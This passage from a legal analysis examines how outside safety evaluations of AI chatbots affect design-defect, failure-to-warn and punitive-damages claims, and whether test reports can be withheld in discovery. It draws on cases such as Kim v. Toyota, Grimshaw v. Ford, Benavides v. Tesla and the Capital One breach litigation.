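In April 2010, William Kim was driving his 2005 Toyota Tundra down a mountain highway in the rain when, he said, an oncoming vehicle crossed into his lane. He swerved, lost control and went over the edge, and the crash left him quadriplegic. He and his wife argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was only optional. Their expert estimated that including it would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 per truck. A Toyota manager testified that one of the company's engineers had recommended making it standard, but that no competitor offered it on a 2005 pickup, even as an option. The jury found for Toyota.

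In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), Justice Kruger upheld the verdict and ruled that a manufacturer may not use evidence of industry custom to argue that it behaved reasonably and so cannot be liable. But the manufacturer may use it to help jurors judge whether the design struck the right balance between safety, cost and function, since competitors' choices may reflect their own research.

Kruger set out three steps for trial judges:

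1. The party offering the evidence must show that it bears on causation or on one of the risk-benefit factors from *Barker*, such as the likelihood of harm or the feasibility of a safer design.
2. The judge may still exclude it if it would waste too much time, mislead the jury or cause unfair prejudice.
3. If the other side asks in time, the judge must tell jurors how they may and may not use it.

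In Kruger, "custom" meant the industry's use of the challenged design. Hiring an evaluator is not a design, so Alder would struggle to pass the first step with evidence that all its rivals hire one. It would do better with evidence that rivals use the same safeguard, or that they tried a stronger one and their chatbots became much less useful. The failure rate the evaluator found fits the test best because it measures how likely the danger is.

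In a concurring opinion, Judge Dato worried that jurors would hear about other makers' choices without learning the reasons for them. Dato compared this to telling jurors that a product had won the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval without explaining the criteria. The same objection applies to a system card that only names the organisation that tested the model. Alder would need a witness who could explain what the evaluator did and what the results meant.

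California developers especially need such a witness, because they bear the burden of justifying a design and can hardly meet it without evidence of how large the risks are. *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, two of the 2025 chatbot suits that Ramakrishnan cites, are in California's state courts.

In *Kim*, Kruger decided only how custom bears on the risk-benefit test, which leaves some questions open. The ruling was also easier because the Kims had introduced much of the evidence themselves. They used it to argue that Toyota left out stability control because it saw no competitive advantage in it. A family could use rivals' practices against Alder in the same way.

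### The bicycle helmet in federal court

In 2007 a car hit David F. Covell while he was cycling, and he suffered serious brain injuries. His parents sued Bell Sports, which made his helmet, over the helmet's design and its lack of warnings about impacts to the edge. The trial judge let Bell's expert rely on the Consumer Product Safety Commission's helmet standard, a federal regulation that covers impact resistance, testing and labels. Experts for both sides agreed that the helmet met the standard. The jury found that the helmet was not defective.

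Judge Aldisert (2011), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the verdict in *David Covell v. Bell Sports Inc*. He relied on an earlier prediction that Pennsylvania would adopt the Restatement (Third), whose definition of a defect includes ideas from negligence. That prediction proved wrong in 2014, when the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania kept the older Restatement in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*.

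Aldisert also held that the Federal Rules of Evidence determine what is relevant in federal court, even when state law governs the claim. Under those rules, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. Federal judges can still use this reasoning to admit evidence that a Pennsylvania state court would exclude. LexBlog's *Federal Court Rules That Defendants Compliance With Industry and Govt Standards Admissible* (2022) reports that in *Lehmann v. Louisville Ladder*, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania admitted compliance evidence and disagreed with the state's intermediate court.

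State product law still determines which facts matter, however. Aldisert thought the helmet standard relevant partly because compliance made it more likely that Bell had taken "all possible care". That phrase comes from the Restatement (Third)'s definition of a manufacturing defect, under which such care is no defence. Since *Tincher*, a plaintiff bringing a Pennsylvania design claim in either state or federal court can argue that the maker's care does not matter. Moving a case from state to federal court might improve Alder's chances of having its evidence admitted, but the federal court might still exclude it.

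Bell also benefited from a government standard. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third), a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is evidence the jury may weigh. A voluntary evaluation would not count as compliance with a regulation, so Alder would have to rely on the more general principle that industry practice can help show whether a safer design was practicable.

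### What an evaluation can prove about a design

Pennsylvania and California both let plaintiffs prove a design defect by either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test. The Restatement (Third) instead requires them to show a reasonable alternative design.

| Test | When a design is defective | What an outside evaluation could help prove |
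|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations (Pennsylvania's wording) | The danger is "unknowable and unacceptable" to the ordinary consumer | That the danger was hidden from ordinary users |
| Risk-utility | The probability and seriousness of harm outweigh the burden or cost of precautions | How often the safeguards fail, how serious the failures are and what a repair would cost |
| Reasonable alternative design | A reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | That the risk was foreseeable and that a safer version worked |

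Under the consumer-expectations test, good testing can help the plaintiff. If specialists needed four weeks to find that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, an ordinary user could hardly have known. Alder could point to its system card, but that would help only if jurors believed that ordinary users read it. Advertising that outside experts had tested the chatbot could also lead users to expect more of it.

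An evaluator's measurements are most directly useful under the risk-utility test. Jurors may also consider whether users could have protected themselves and whether a safer substitute was available, so an evaluation comparing several chatbots could help either side.

Where a plaintiff must produce an alternative design, an evaluator's report may already contain one. Suppose the evaluator tests two versions of Alder's chatbot. The version Alder plans to release fails in 30 of 100 long conversations about self-harm. A second version, which repeats information about crisis services every 20 messages, fails in 4 of 100, but it needlessly interrupts 6 of 100 harmless conversations. If Alder releases the first version, the report gives the family evidence of a foreseeable risk, a working alternative and a measure of that alternative's main drawback. Without the report, they would have to hire an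 expert to build and test an alternative after the death. A recommendation to "strengthen the safeguards" would help them less, because nobody would have measured its benefits or drawbacks.

Plaintiffs can lose even when they have a tested alternative. The Kims lost despite having a working technology, an estimate of its price and an engineer's recommendation. Toyota argued that stability control would not have prevented the crash, because it helps a vehicle go where the driver steers and Kim had steered towards the embankment. Alder might similarly argue that the user had seen the crisis information many times and ignored it.

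The same report can support a failure-to-warn claim even if the plaintiff proposes no alternative design. It shows that Alder knew of the danger before release, so the parties would instead dispute what Alder told users and whether a better warning would have made a difference. A warning that the safeguards become unreliable in long conversations might have led a parent to limit a child's use, even if the child would have ignored it.

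### Custom and the state of the art

A developer may also make a state-of-the-art argument, which is that its model was as safe as the technology of the time allowed. Kruger distinguishes the state of the art, meaning what an industry can do, from custom, meaning what it does.

In *Kim*, industry custom favoured Toyota because no manufacturer had made stability control standard on a 2005 pickup. But the technology already existed, and Toyota had put it in Lexus models in the 1990s and made it standard on some sport-utility vehicles by 2004. The Kims argued that pickups needed it for the same reasons.

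An outside evaluation can support a state-of-the-art argument if the evaluator looked for the danger with the best methods available and did not find it. If the evaluator did find the danger, the developer would have to show that nobody yet knew how to reduce it. Findings about other models also matter. If an evaluator had reported the same weakness in a rival's chatbot six months earlier, Alder would have trouble convincing jurors that the field could not have known about the danger.

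Alder might also use comparative tests to show that its chatbot was the safest on the market. According to the commentary to the Restatement (Third), quoted in Kruger, such proof can make it difficult for a plaintiff to show that a safer design was practicable. However, a product can be safer than all its competitors and still be defective.

### Whether failing to test is a separate wrong

A maker's duty to test has a long history in negligence law. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without subjecting its parts to "ordinary and simple tests", even though it had bought the wheels from a reputable manufacturer. Similarly, a company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model may still have to test the finished chatbot, even if the developer is reputable and the underlying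 model has been evaluated.

Failure to test is harder to treat as a separate wrong in strict liability. Bexis argues that it belongs only in negligence, because Pennsylvania recognises three kinds of defect (manufacturing, design and warning) and a missing test is none of them. Bexis adds that Pennsylvania courts generally do not recognise failure to test as a separate claim at all. Bexis writes from the defence side, but the argument follows from strict liability's focus on the product. A chatbot's safeguards may be excellent or poor whether or not it was tested.

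In practice, plaintiffs use a missing test to support another claim. In a negligence claim, the missing test is evidence of carelessness. In a design or warning claim, the plaintiff's expert can run the test and show jurors the danger it reveals. If Birch never hired an evaluator, for instance, the family's expert could test the chatbot after the death, provided Birch had kept a copy of the version the user spoke to.

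Plaintiffs who stress a lack of testing can end up allowing the defendant to explain that no tests were required. Bexis describes *Hrymoc v. Ethicon* (2023), a New Jersey case about pelvic mesh implants. The plaintiffs persuaded the trial judge to exclude evidence that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the implants for sale without requiring clinical trials. They then made the lack of trials a central theme of their case. New Jersey's highest court held that they had "opened the door" and that the company should have been allowed to explain that the agency had not required trials. If the family criticises Birch for not using an evaluator, Birch may likewise be able to tell jurors that no law required one.

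Plaintiffs therefore have to decide whether to keep a negligence claim. Michael Sullivan dropped his and kept the scaffold's compliance with safety standards from the jury. A Pennsylvania family that did the same could keep out much of the evidence of Alder's diligence, but it would lose its best chance to argue that Alder tested too little. Dropping the claim may be worthwhile if Alder's testing was thorough. Against Birch, the family would probably want to keep it.

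### Whether a chatbot is a product

These product liability rules apply only to products. Section 402A covers someone who "sells any product" that reaches the user without substantial change. The Restatement (Third) defines products mainly as tangible goods, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. It excludes services.

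A developer can argue that a hosted chatbot is a service because the user sends messages to the company's computers and receives replies, but never owns or possesses a copy of the model. Plaintiffs can answer that the company, much like a carmaker, designs one chatbot, offers it to millions of people on standard terms and controls its safety features. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida court treated a chatbot as a product.

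A court may refuse to impose strict liability even when a physical object caused the harm. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), as Bexis recounts, a patient sued a hospital over a defective jaw implant. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the hospital would not be strictly liable even if it had "marketed" the implant. A clinic that offered counselling through Alder's chatbot could likewise argue that it was providing care, not selling a product. Alder's own argument would be weaker because it made the chatbot, whereas the hospital had only supplied someone else's implant.

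The answer may also depend on how the developer releases the model. A downloadable model looks more like a product, but the developer may give it away, and users can alter it before it harms anyone. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release, private access and a developer's internal use among the situations that product liability may not cover. Negligence can apply to all of them.

If a court decides that Alder's chatbot is a service, the family will generally have to prove negligence. In California, Alder would no longer have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In Pennsylvania, Alder's four weeks of testing and anything the evaluator neglected to test would become relevant evidence.

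Product liability has a malfunction doctrine, which lets some plaintiffs use the way a product failed as evidence that it was defective. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a similar rule in negligence for models that clearly violate legitimate expectations of safe performance. The family could then take its case to a jury without further proof that Alder had been careless, and Alder would probably respond with its testing record.

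## Trials in which a company knew of a hazard and did not act

An adverse finding weakens a developer's legal position if the developer doesn't act on it. Suppose Alder's evaluator reports that the chatbot's safeguards fail in 30 of 100 long conversations about self-harm, Alder releases it unchanged, and a user dies after such a conversation. If the jury sees the report, it helps prove that the danger was foreseeable, that Alder should have warned users and, if anyone had proposed a fix, that a precaution was available.

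The family can also ask for punitive damages, which may be several times the compensation. The report matters most to this claim, because a company must know about a danger to consciously disregard it.

### California's test for punitive damages

To win punitive damages under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Malice means either an intention to injure or "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Few people would allege that a chatbot's maker intended to injure anyone, so a claim that the company ignored a test result would usually fall under the second meaning.

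The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025) defines "knowing disregard" and "despicable" conduct for jurors. A defendant acts with knowing disregard if it is aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them. Conduct is despicable if it is so vile or contemptible that reasonable people would despise it. Knowing of a hazard is therefore not enough for punitive damages. A developer that reads an adverse finding, honestly misjudges it and releases the model may be negligent, but jurors could still decide that its conduct was not despicable.

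Oppression means despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in knowing disregard of their rights. Fraud means misrepresenting or concealing an important fact with intent to cause harm. A system card that leaves out the evaluator's worst result might look like concealment, but the family would also have to prove that the company intended harm. Malice is probably easier to prove.

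A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the misconduct, authorised it, or later learned of it and approved it. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. If a junior researcher at Alder reads the evaluator's report and forgets to pass it on, Alder may well be negligent, but the family would struggle to prove malice. The family would have a much better claim if the executive who approved the release had read the report.

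Jurors who decide to award punitive damages must consider how reprehensible the company's conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the harm, and how much would deter a company of that size. According to the commentary on the jury instruction, the US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might come close to the constitutional limit. If the compensation is large, punitive damages equal to it may be the most that the Constitution allows.

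### The crash tests of the Ford Pinto

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe and disfiguring injuries.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1981), Justice Tamura described how the Ford Pinto was designed. The plaintiffs had won at trial, so he had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to them.

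Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car could meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in a 20-mile-per-hour impact, and it could not. When one production car hit a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour, the impact tore the filler neck from the fuel tank and a bolt head punctured the tank. Ford broke no rule, because the standard was only a proposal, but it learned from the tests what would happen in a rear-end collision.

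Ford's engineers had also tested remedies. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 miles per hour. A Pinto with two added structural members passed at 20 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31. The plaintiffs could therefore use Ford's own files as evidence of both the danger and the safer designs. According to the evidence, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision with a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour for $15.30 per car. The plaintiffs' evidence put the speed of the actual impact at 28 to 37 miles per hour.

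Much of the trial concerned who had seen the crash-test results. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. Copp's successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. At an April 1971 meeting chaired by a vice president, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by postponing even minor repairs. The report recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective devices costing $4 to $8 per car, which would save $20.9 million.

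Ford argued that two engineers who knew of the defects were not managers, because they had told Copp they could not change the design. Tamura replied that, if so, someone with managerial authority had made the decision. He also quoted an earlier opinion's warning that a company should not escape liability by leaving crucial policy decisions to an employee with a nonmanagerial title. An AI developer could face the same reply if it let a mid-level product manager overrule its evaluators.

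The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that figure. Gray's heirs received $559,680 but no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in a wrongful death claim. Her estate could have sought them in a separate claim, an option the family of a chatbot user who has died would need to consider early.

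Grimshaw had an easier test to meet than a plaintiff would today. Ford asked the trial judge to require clear and convincing evidence of malice, but the judge refused, and the appellate court agreed with him. The present statute requires both that standard of proof and despicable conduct. The Pinto evidence might satisfy the modern test, but the verdict does not establish that it would.

Ford also objected to the trial judge's instruction that jurors could infer malice from conscious disregard of the "possible results" of its conduct. Its argument, which also matters for AI, was that a safer design is nearly always possible, so this wording could make almost any design decision malicious. Tamura agreed that the law concerns probable injury, but he found that the wording had not affected the verdict, since the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain.

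Whether injury is probable is harder to judge when a product rarely fails but has many users. Suppose 10,000 people a year have long conversations about self-harm with Alder's chatbot, the safeguards fail in 2 of every 100 conversations, and 1 failure in 100 leads to serious injury. Each person's risk is 1 in 5,000, but Alder should expect two injuries a year (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01). Tamura wrote of the probability of injury to "members of the consuming public" and of thousands of purchasers in danger, which favours considering all users together. On that approach, even an uncommon failure could make injury probable if the chatbot is popular, and the parties would then dispute whether releasing it was despicable.

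Jurors may consider the danger to other users when they decide how reprehensible the company's conduct was. But under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), they may not increase the award to punish the company for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

### What the "Pinto memo" was

In 1973, after Gray's crash, Ford prepared a memo to argue against stricter federal rules on fuel systems. It compared a repair costing $11 per car with the social cost of deaths and burns from fires in rollovers, for cars sold in the United States by every manufacturer. Ford took the value of a life from the federal safety regulator's figures. Popular accounts mistakenly cite the memo as proof that Ford calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than repairing the Pinto.

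Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined the trial record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to Overlawyered, a blog on litigation, he found that the common beliefs about the "smoking gun" memo are false. The Court of Appeal did rely on a separate document, a 1971 report on the savings from postponing repairs. The two are easy to confuse, especially since Justice Tamura, who wrote the court's opinion, accused Ford of "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

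Schwartz found it plausible that Ford had turned down a stronger bumper, a smoother axle housing and extra reinforcement mainly because of their cost, about $9 per car in all, while knowing that this would increase the chance of deaths. But he warned against treating Tamura's appeal opinion as a neutral history. Tamura did not mention Ford's main position at trial, which was that the Galaxie had been travelling at more than 50 miles per hour. If jurors had believed that, they might have concluded that a modest repair would not have saved Gray.

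Later accounts have also overstated the award. No appeals court ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million, and Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, corrected a news story reporting that the Court of Appeal had done so.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further than Schwartz. They argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate departments doing their own work. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony about the April 1971 meeting, though jurors looking for someone to blame may well have seen more deliberation than there was. Even on Lee and Ermann's account, a company whose departments fail to pass on a serious finding can be negligent, because negligence does not depend on what any one manager intended. Punitive damages would be harder to justify, since the plaintiff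 must connect the misconduct to a particular level of management.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

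In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, which came to $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate of Benavides. The inattention of the driver, McGee, reduced Tesla's share of the blame but did not protect it from punitive damages. Similarly, an AI developer could still be found liable even if a user misused its chatbot.

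*Benavides v. Tesla* is weaker evidence than *Grimshaw* about ignored test results, because part of the dispute concerned Tesla's advertising. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports Tesla's objection that jurors should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. A company's publicity can make a known weakness more damaging. If Alder advertised that outside experts had confirmed its chatbot's safety, the family could present the advertisement alongside the evaluator's report of failures.

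In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups filed briefs in July supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes one brief against making carmakers adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) summarises another brief's argument that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

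The punitive award against Tesla may be more likely to be reduced than the finding of liability is to be overturned. The award is about 4.7 times the $42.6 million in compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cut it to three times the compensation if the court does not throw out the verdict. Three times $42.6 million is about $128 million.

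### Meta and its young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced three trials in 2026 over harm to young people. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen had leaked the company's internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers, and what the company knew became a central issue in the litigation.

In the Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

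A California jury can award punitive damages only under the test in section 3294, so the verdict implies more than a failure to take reasonable care. It does not show which documents persuaded the jurors. A higher court could also reverse the verdict without deciding what Meta knew. Federal law protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, so KGM's lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling. The companies objected repeatedly that the evidence strayed into content, and the court could reverse on that ground.

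A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with state prosecutors and set a $375 million penalty against Meta, which said it would appeal. Because the state brought the case, the penalty does not indicate what an injured person could recover in punitive damages.

In the third trial, which began in Oakland in August, a group of state attorneys general alleged that Meta knew it was exposing children to serious mental harm and misled the public about it. Meta settled about a week into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, according to News From The States. The agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories provides for up to $17.1 billion, and a separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook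 and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the judge signed the main agreement on August 26. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

The settlement suggests that Meta preferred a very large, certain cost to the risk of a verdict, but it is not a finding about what Meta knew. Companies settle for many reasons, including the expense of litigation and the publicity of a long trial. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have since made related allegations against OpenAI, including insufficient safety testing.

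### Companies that knew of a risk and avoided punishment

A company that knew of a danger is not always liable for punitive damages. In *Loitz v. Remington Arms Co.* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court set aside a punitive award over a shotgun barrel that had burst. Remington knew that other barrels of the same model had burst, but it had investigated the incidents and attributed them to overloaded ammunition. It could support that explanation with evidence, although the injured man's experts rejected it.

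In *Satcher v. Honda Motor Co.* (1995), a motorcyclist with a serious leg injury argued that Honda should have fitted leg guards. Honda could not deny that riders hurt their legs in collisions, and the main dispute was over the remedy. Researchers disagreed about whether guards would prevent more injuries than they caused, and manufacturers did not generally fit them. A federal appeals court threw out the punitive damages.

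Compliance with a standard can also help a defendant, as it did in *Hernandez*, the forklift case in Hurwitz and Lu's survey. But a good result on a recognised evaluation would help a developer much less if the same evaluation had also found the hazard that the developer ignored.

In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of homicide over deaths in another Pinto. Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the car was safe but that the prosecutor had not proved the case. A criminal prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than a civil plaintiff, and the foreman said that a few jurors felt "shortchanged" by how little evidence the judge had let them see. The standard of proof and the limits on evidence may explain the difference from *Grimshaw* as much as Ford's conduct does.

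Remington and Honda, unlike Ford, could each make a technical argument for leaving its product alone. Remington disputed the cause of the accidents, and Honda disputed the benefit of the proposed repair. On the evidence Tamura accepted, Ford's own tests had identified the cause and shown that repairs worked, which left money as its main reason for not making them.

The famous cases show that ignoring a warning can be very costly, but not how often it leads to punishment. People remember *Grimshaw* because of the $125 million, and few of the more than one hundred other suits over Pinto fires are well known. *Benavides* would have produced no verdict if Tesla had accepted a $60 million settlement, which Electrek says it rejected. TikTok and Snap settled with KGM before trial for undisclosed sums. Companies that repair a hazard in time may never be sued over it, so their decisions seldom appear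 in court records.

### What counts as acting on a finding

Under California's instruction, jurors decide whether the company deliberately failed to avoid the danger, so a genuine attempt to avoid it should count in the company's favour even if the attempt fails. The evidence in *Grimshaw* was that engineers in the industry responded to a failed fuel-system test by redesigning and retesting the part. Ford tested improved versions but sold the car without the improvements. Further research is a poor response to a finding if the company doesn't change the product.

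Suppose Alder responds to the failures in long conversations by retraining the model. The retraining is evidence of care, but Alder cannot know whether it worked without a retest. The best retest would use the evaluator's original method, so that the failure rates are comparable, and would also check whether the retraining caused new problems. If the rate falls from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100, Alder has a good answer to a claim of conscious disregard, though the family could still argue that 3 is too many.

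A warning can be enough when the person who receives it can avoid the danger, as a parent might by limiting a child's use. It would do little for an adult already in crisis, and if the hazard were cheap to fix, a warning alone would look like an excuse. Alder would also need to make sure its advertising did not contradict the warning.

Delaying a release helps only if the developer uses the time to address the problem. If the developer then releases the same model, the delay mostly shows that managers took the finding seriously but stopped trying to fix it. If delay is impractical, Alder could release the chatbot with a limit on conversation length until the repair is ready. Alder runs the chatbot on its own computers, so it can also act on a finding that arrives after release without a recall. An executive who learns of the failures in July and leaves the chatbot unchanged may be approving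 the danger from then on.

Sometimes the developer has good grounds for rejecting the finding. The evaluator may have tested an older version, used an unrealistic prompt or counted harmless replies as failures. Alder should then record its reasons before the release, with the evidence and the name of the person who decided. Inviting the evaluator to reply before then would also help. An explanation that Alder's lawyers first produce after a death is much less convincing, and a note that reads only "risk accepted" proves that Alder knew of the risk but gives no reason for accepting it.

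Cost is the hardest reason to record for declining a precaution. Under Hand's formula, a company may decline a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, yet the Court of Appeal treated Ford's weighing of costs as evidence of malice. The two are partly compatible, because on the plaintiffs' evidence the Pinto's repairs were cheap and would have prevented terrible injuries, so Ford would probably have failed Hand's test as well. The report discussed in April 1971 also covered what Ford would save. Alder would keep a better record by estimating how many users each option might injure and how many it might help, including those who would lose a useful service if the safeguards became too strict. Jurors might still dislike the calculation, but they would see that Alder had taken the people at risk into account.

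## Rulings on whether test reports reach the jury

An adverse finding can influence a verdict only if the plaintiff's lawyers obtain it in discovery and the judge lets the jury see it. A developer will usually find it hard to withhold an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because courts protect legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, not safety testing in general. At trial the developer has more room to argue, mainly about how the plaintiff may use the report.

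### Attorney-client privilege and work product

In federal court, a discovery demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. The family can demand the report from Alder and could also subpoena the evaluator. Alder might resist on two grounds.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If Alder emails its lawyer to ask what a 30 percent failure rate means for its liability, the email is probably privileged, but Alder must still disclose the failure rate. Copying a lawyer into an engineering conversation does not make it legal advice. In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails about its training data because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must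 Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

The work-product rule protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. A judge can override this protection if the other side has a substantial need for the material and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. The protection also depends on why the document was written, and a safety report can serve both engineers and lawyers.

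### The report on the Capital One breach

In 2015 the bank Capital One signed a standing contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, so that the bank could respond quickly to a breach. A further agreement in January 2019 set out Mandiant's services, including a final report. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a letter giving Mandiant the same work on the same payment terms, but under the lawyers' direction.

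Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September. Copies later went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant. The bank first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled the budget payments as legal expenses.

Customers sued and asked for the report. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), Judge Anthony Trenga ordered the bank to hand it over. He asked two questions:

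1. Was litigation a real likelihood when Mandiant prepared the report?
2. Would Mandiant have prepared essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation?

The answer to the first question was plainly yes. On the second, the bank had to prove that the report would have been different, and failed because the contracts before and after the breach described identical services. Trenga treated the report's wide distribution as further evidence that the bank needed it for its business.

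Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a response firm on retainer. Trenga answered that they could still protect work done for their lawyers by using a different firm, team or scope of work.

A pre-release evaluation would be harder to protect than Mandiant's report. The appeals court whose precedents bound Trenga requires an actual or potential claim "following an actual event or series of events", and before release the chatbot has not hurt anyone. If Alder has every model evaluated, it would also have commissioned the report without the prospect of a lawsuit. Both problems would remain if Alder hired the evaluator through a law firm.

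Alder would have a better argument if families had already sued over an older chatbot and Alder's lawyers had hired a testing firm to reconstruct the conversations at issue, because that work would respond to real claims. But if the firm then ran the same tests on the next model to decide whether it was ready for release, the second report would be much like Mandiant's.

### Two teams at Target

After a data breach at the retailer Target, two Verizon teams investigated. One worked for several payment card brands, and Target did not claim privilege over that team's report. The other worked for Target's outside lawyers, who needed to understand the breach to defend lawsuits that customers had filed almost immediately. The teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

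Banks suing Target argued that it would have had to investigate its data breach even without litigation. In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes privately inspected a sample of the disputed emails and upheld most of Target's claims that the material was protected. He accepted evidence that an internal task force, set up at the lawyers' request, had focused on informing the lawyers rather than repairing the breach. The banks also had no substantial need for the protected material, because they already had another team's report and copies of the computer data. But Keyes ordered Target to disclose its chief executive's updates to the board, which concerned business interests and contained no legal advice.

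A developer could copy this arrangement. Alder's engineers would commission an ordinary evaluation to decide on the release, and its lawyers would separately assess the legal risks. The lawyers' analysis might be protected, but the family would get the failure rates. An executive's summary of those rates for the board would probably be discoverable too.

More recent rulings help companies that investigate after something has gone wrong. In *In re FirstEnergy* (2025), shareholders sought documents from an energy company's internal investigations of a bribery scheme, and the Sixth Circuit protected the documents. Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection in Corporate Internal Investigations* (2025) explains that legal advice keeps its privilege even if a company later uses it for a business decision. This is compatible with *Capital One*,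 where Trenga used the report's later distribution only as evidence of why the bank had wanted it.

General Motors' lawyers interviewed employees about faulty ignition switches and wrote a 325-page report, which GM published and sent to Congress and the Justice Department. According to Courthouse News, GM gave the plaintiffs the report and the documents it cited but withheld the interview notes. Judge Furman allowed this. The plaintiffs had argued that GM held the interviews to fix its recall process and reassure the public, but Steptoe's *Judge Furman Allows GM to Withhold Jenner & Block Interview Notes* reports that legal advice did not have to be the "sole" purpose for GM to withhold the notes.

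### The proposed privilege for self-critical analysis

Companies have also asked courts to protect candid internal safety reviews even when no lawyer took part. This protection dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court shielded the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. The court feared that doctors would not criticise colleagues frankly if a malpractice plaintiff could read what they said. Most states have since protected such medical reviews by statute, according to an opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

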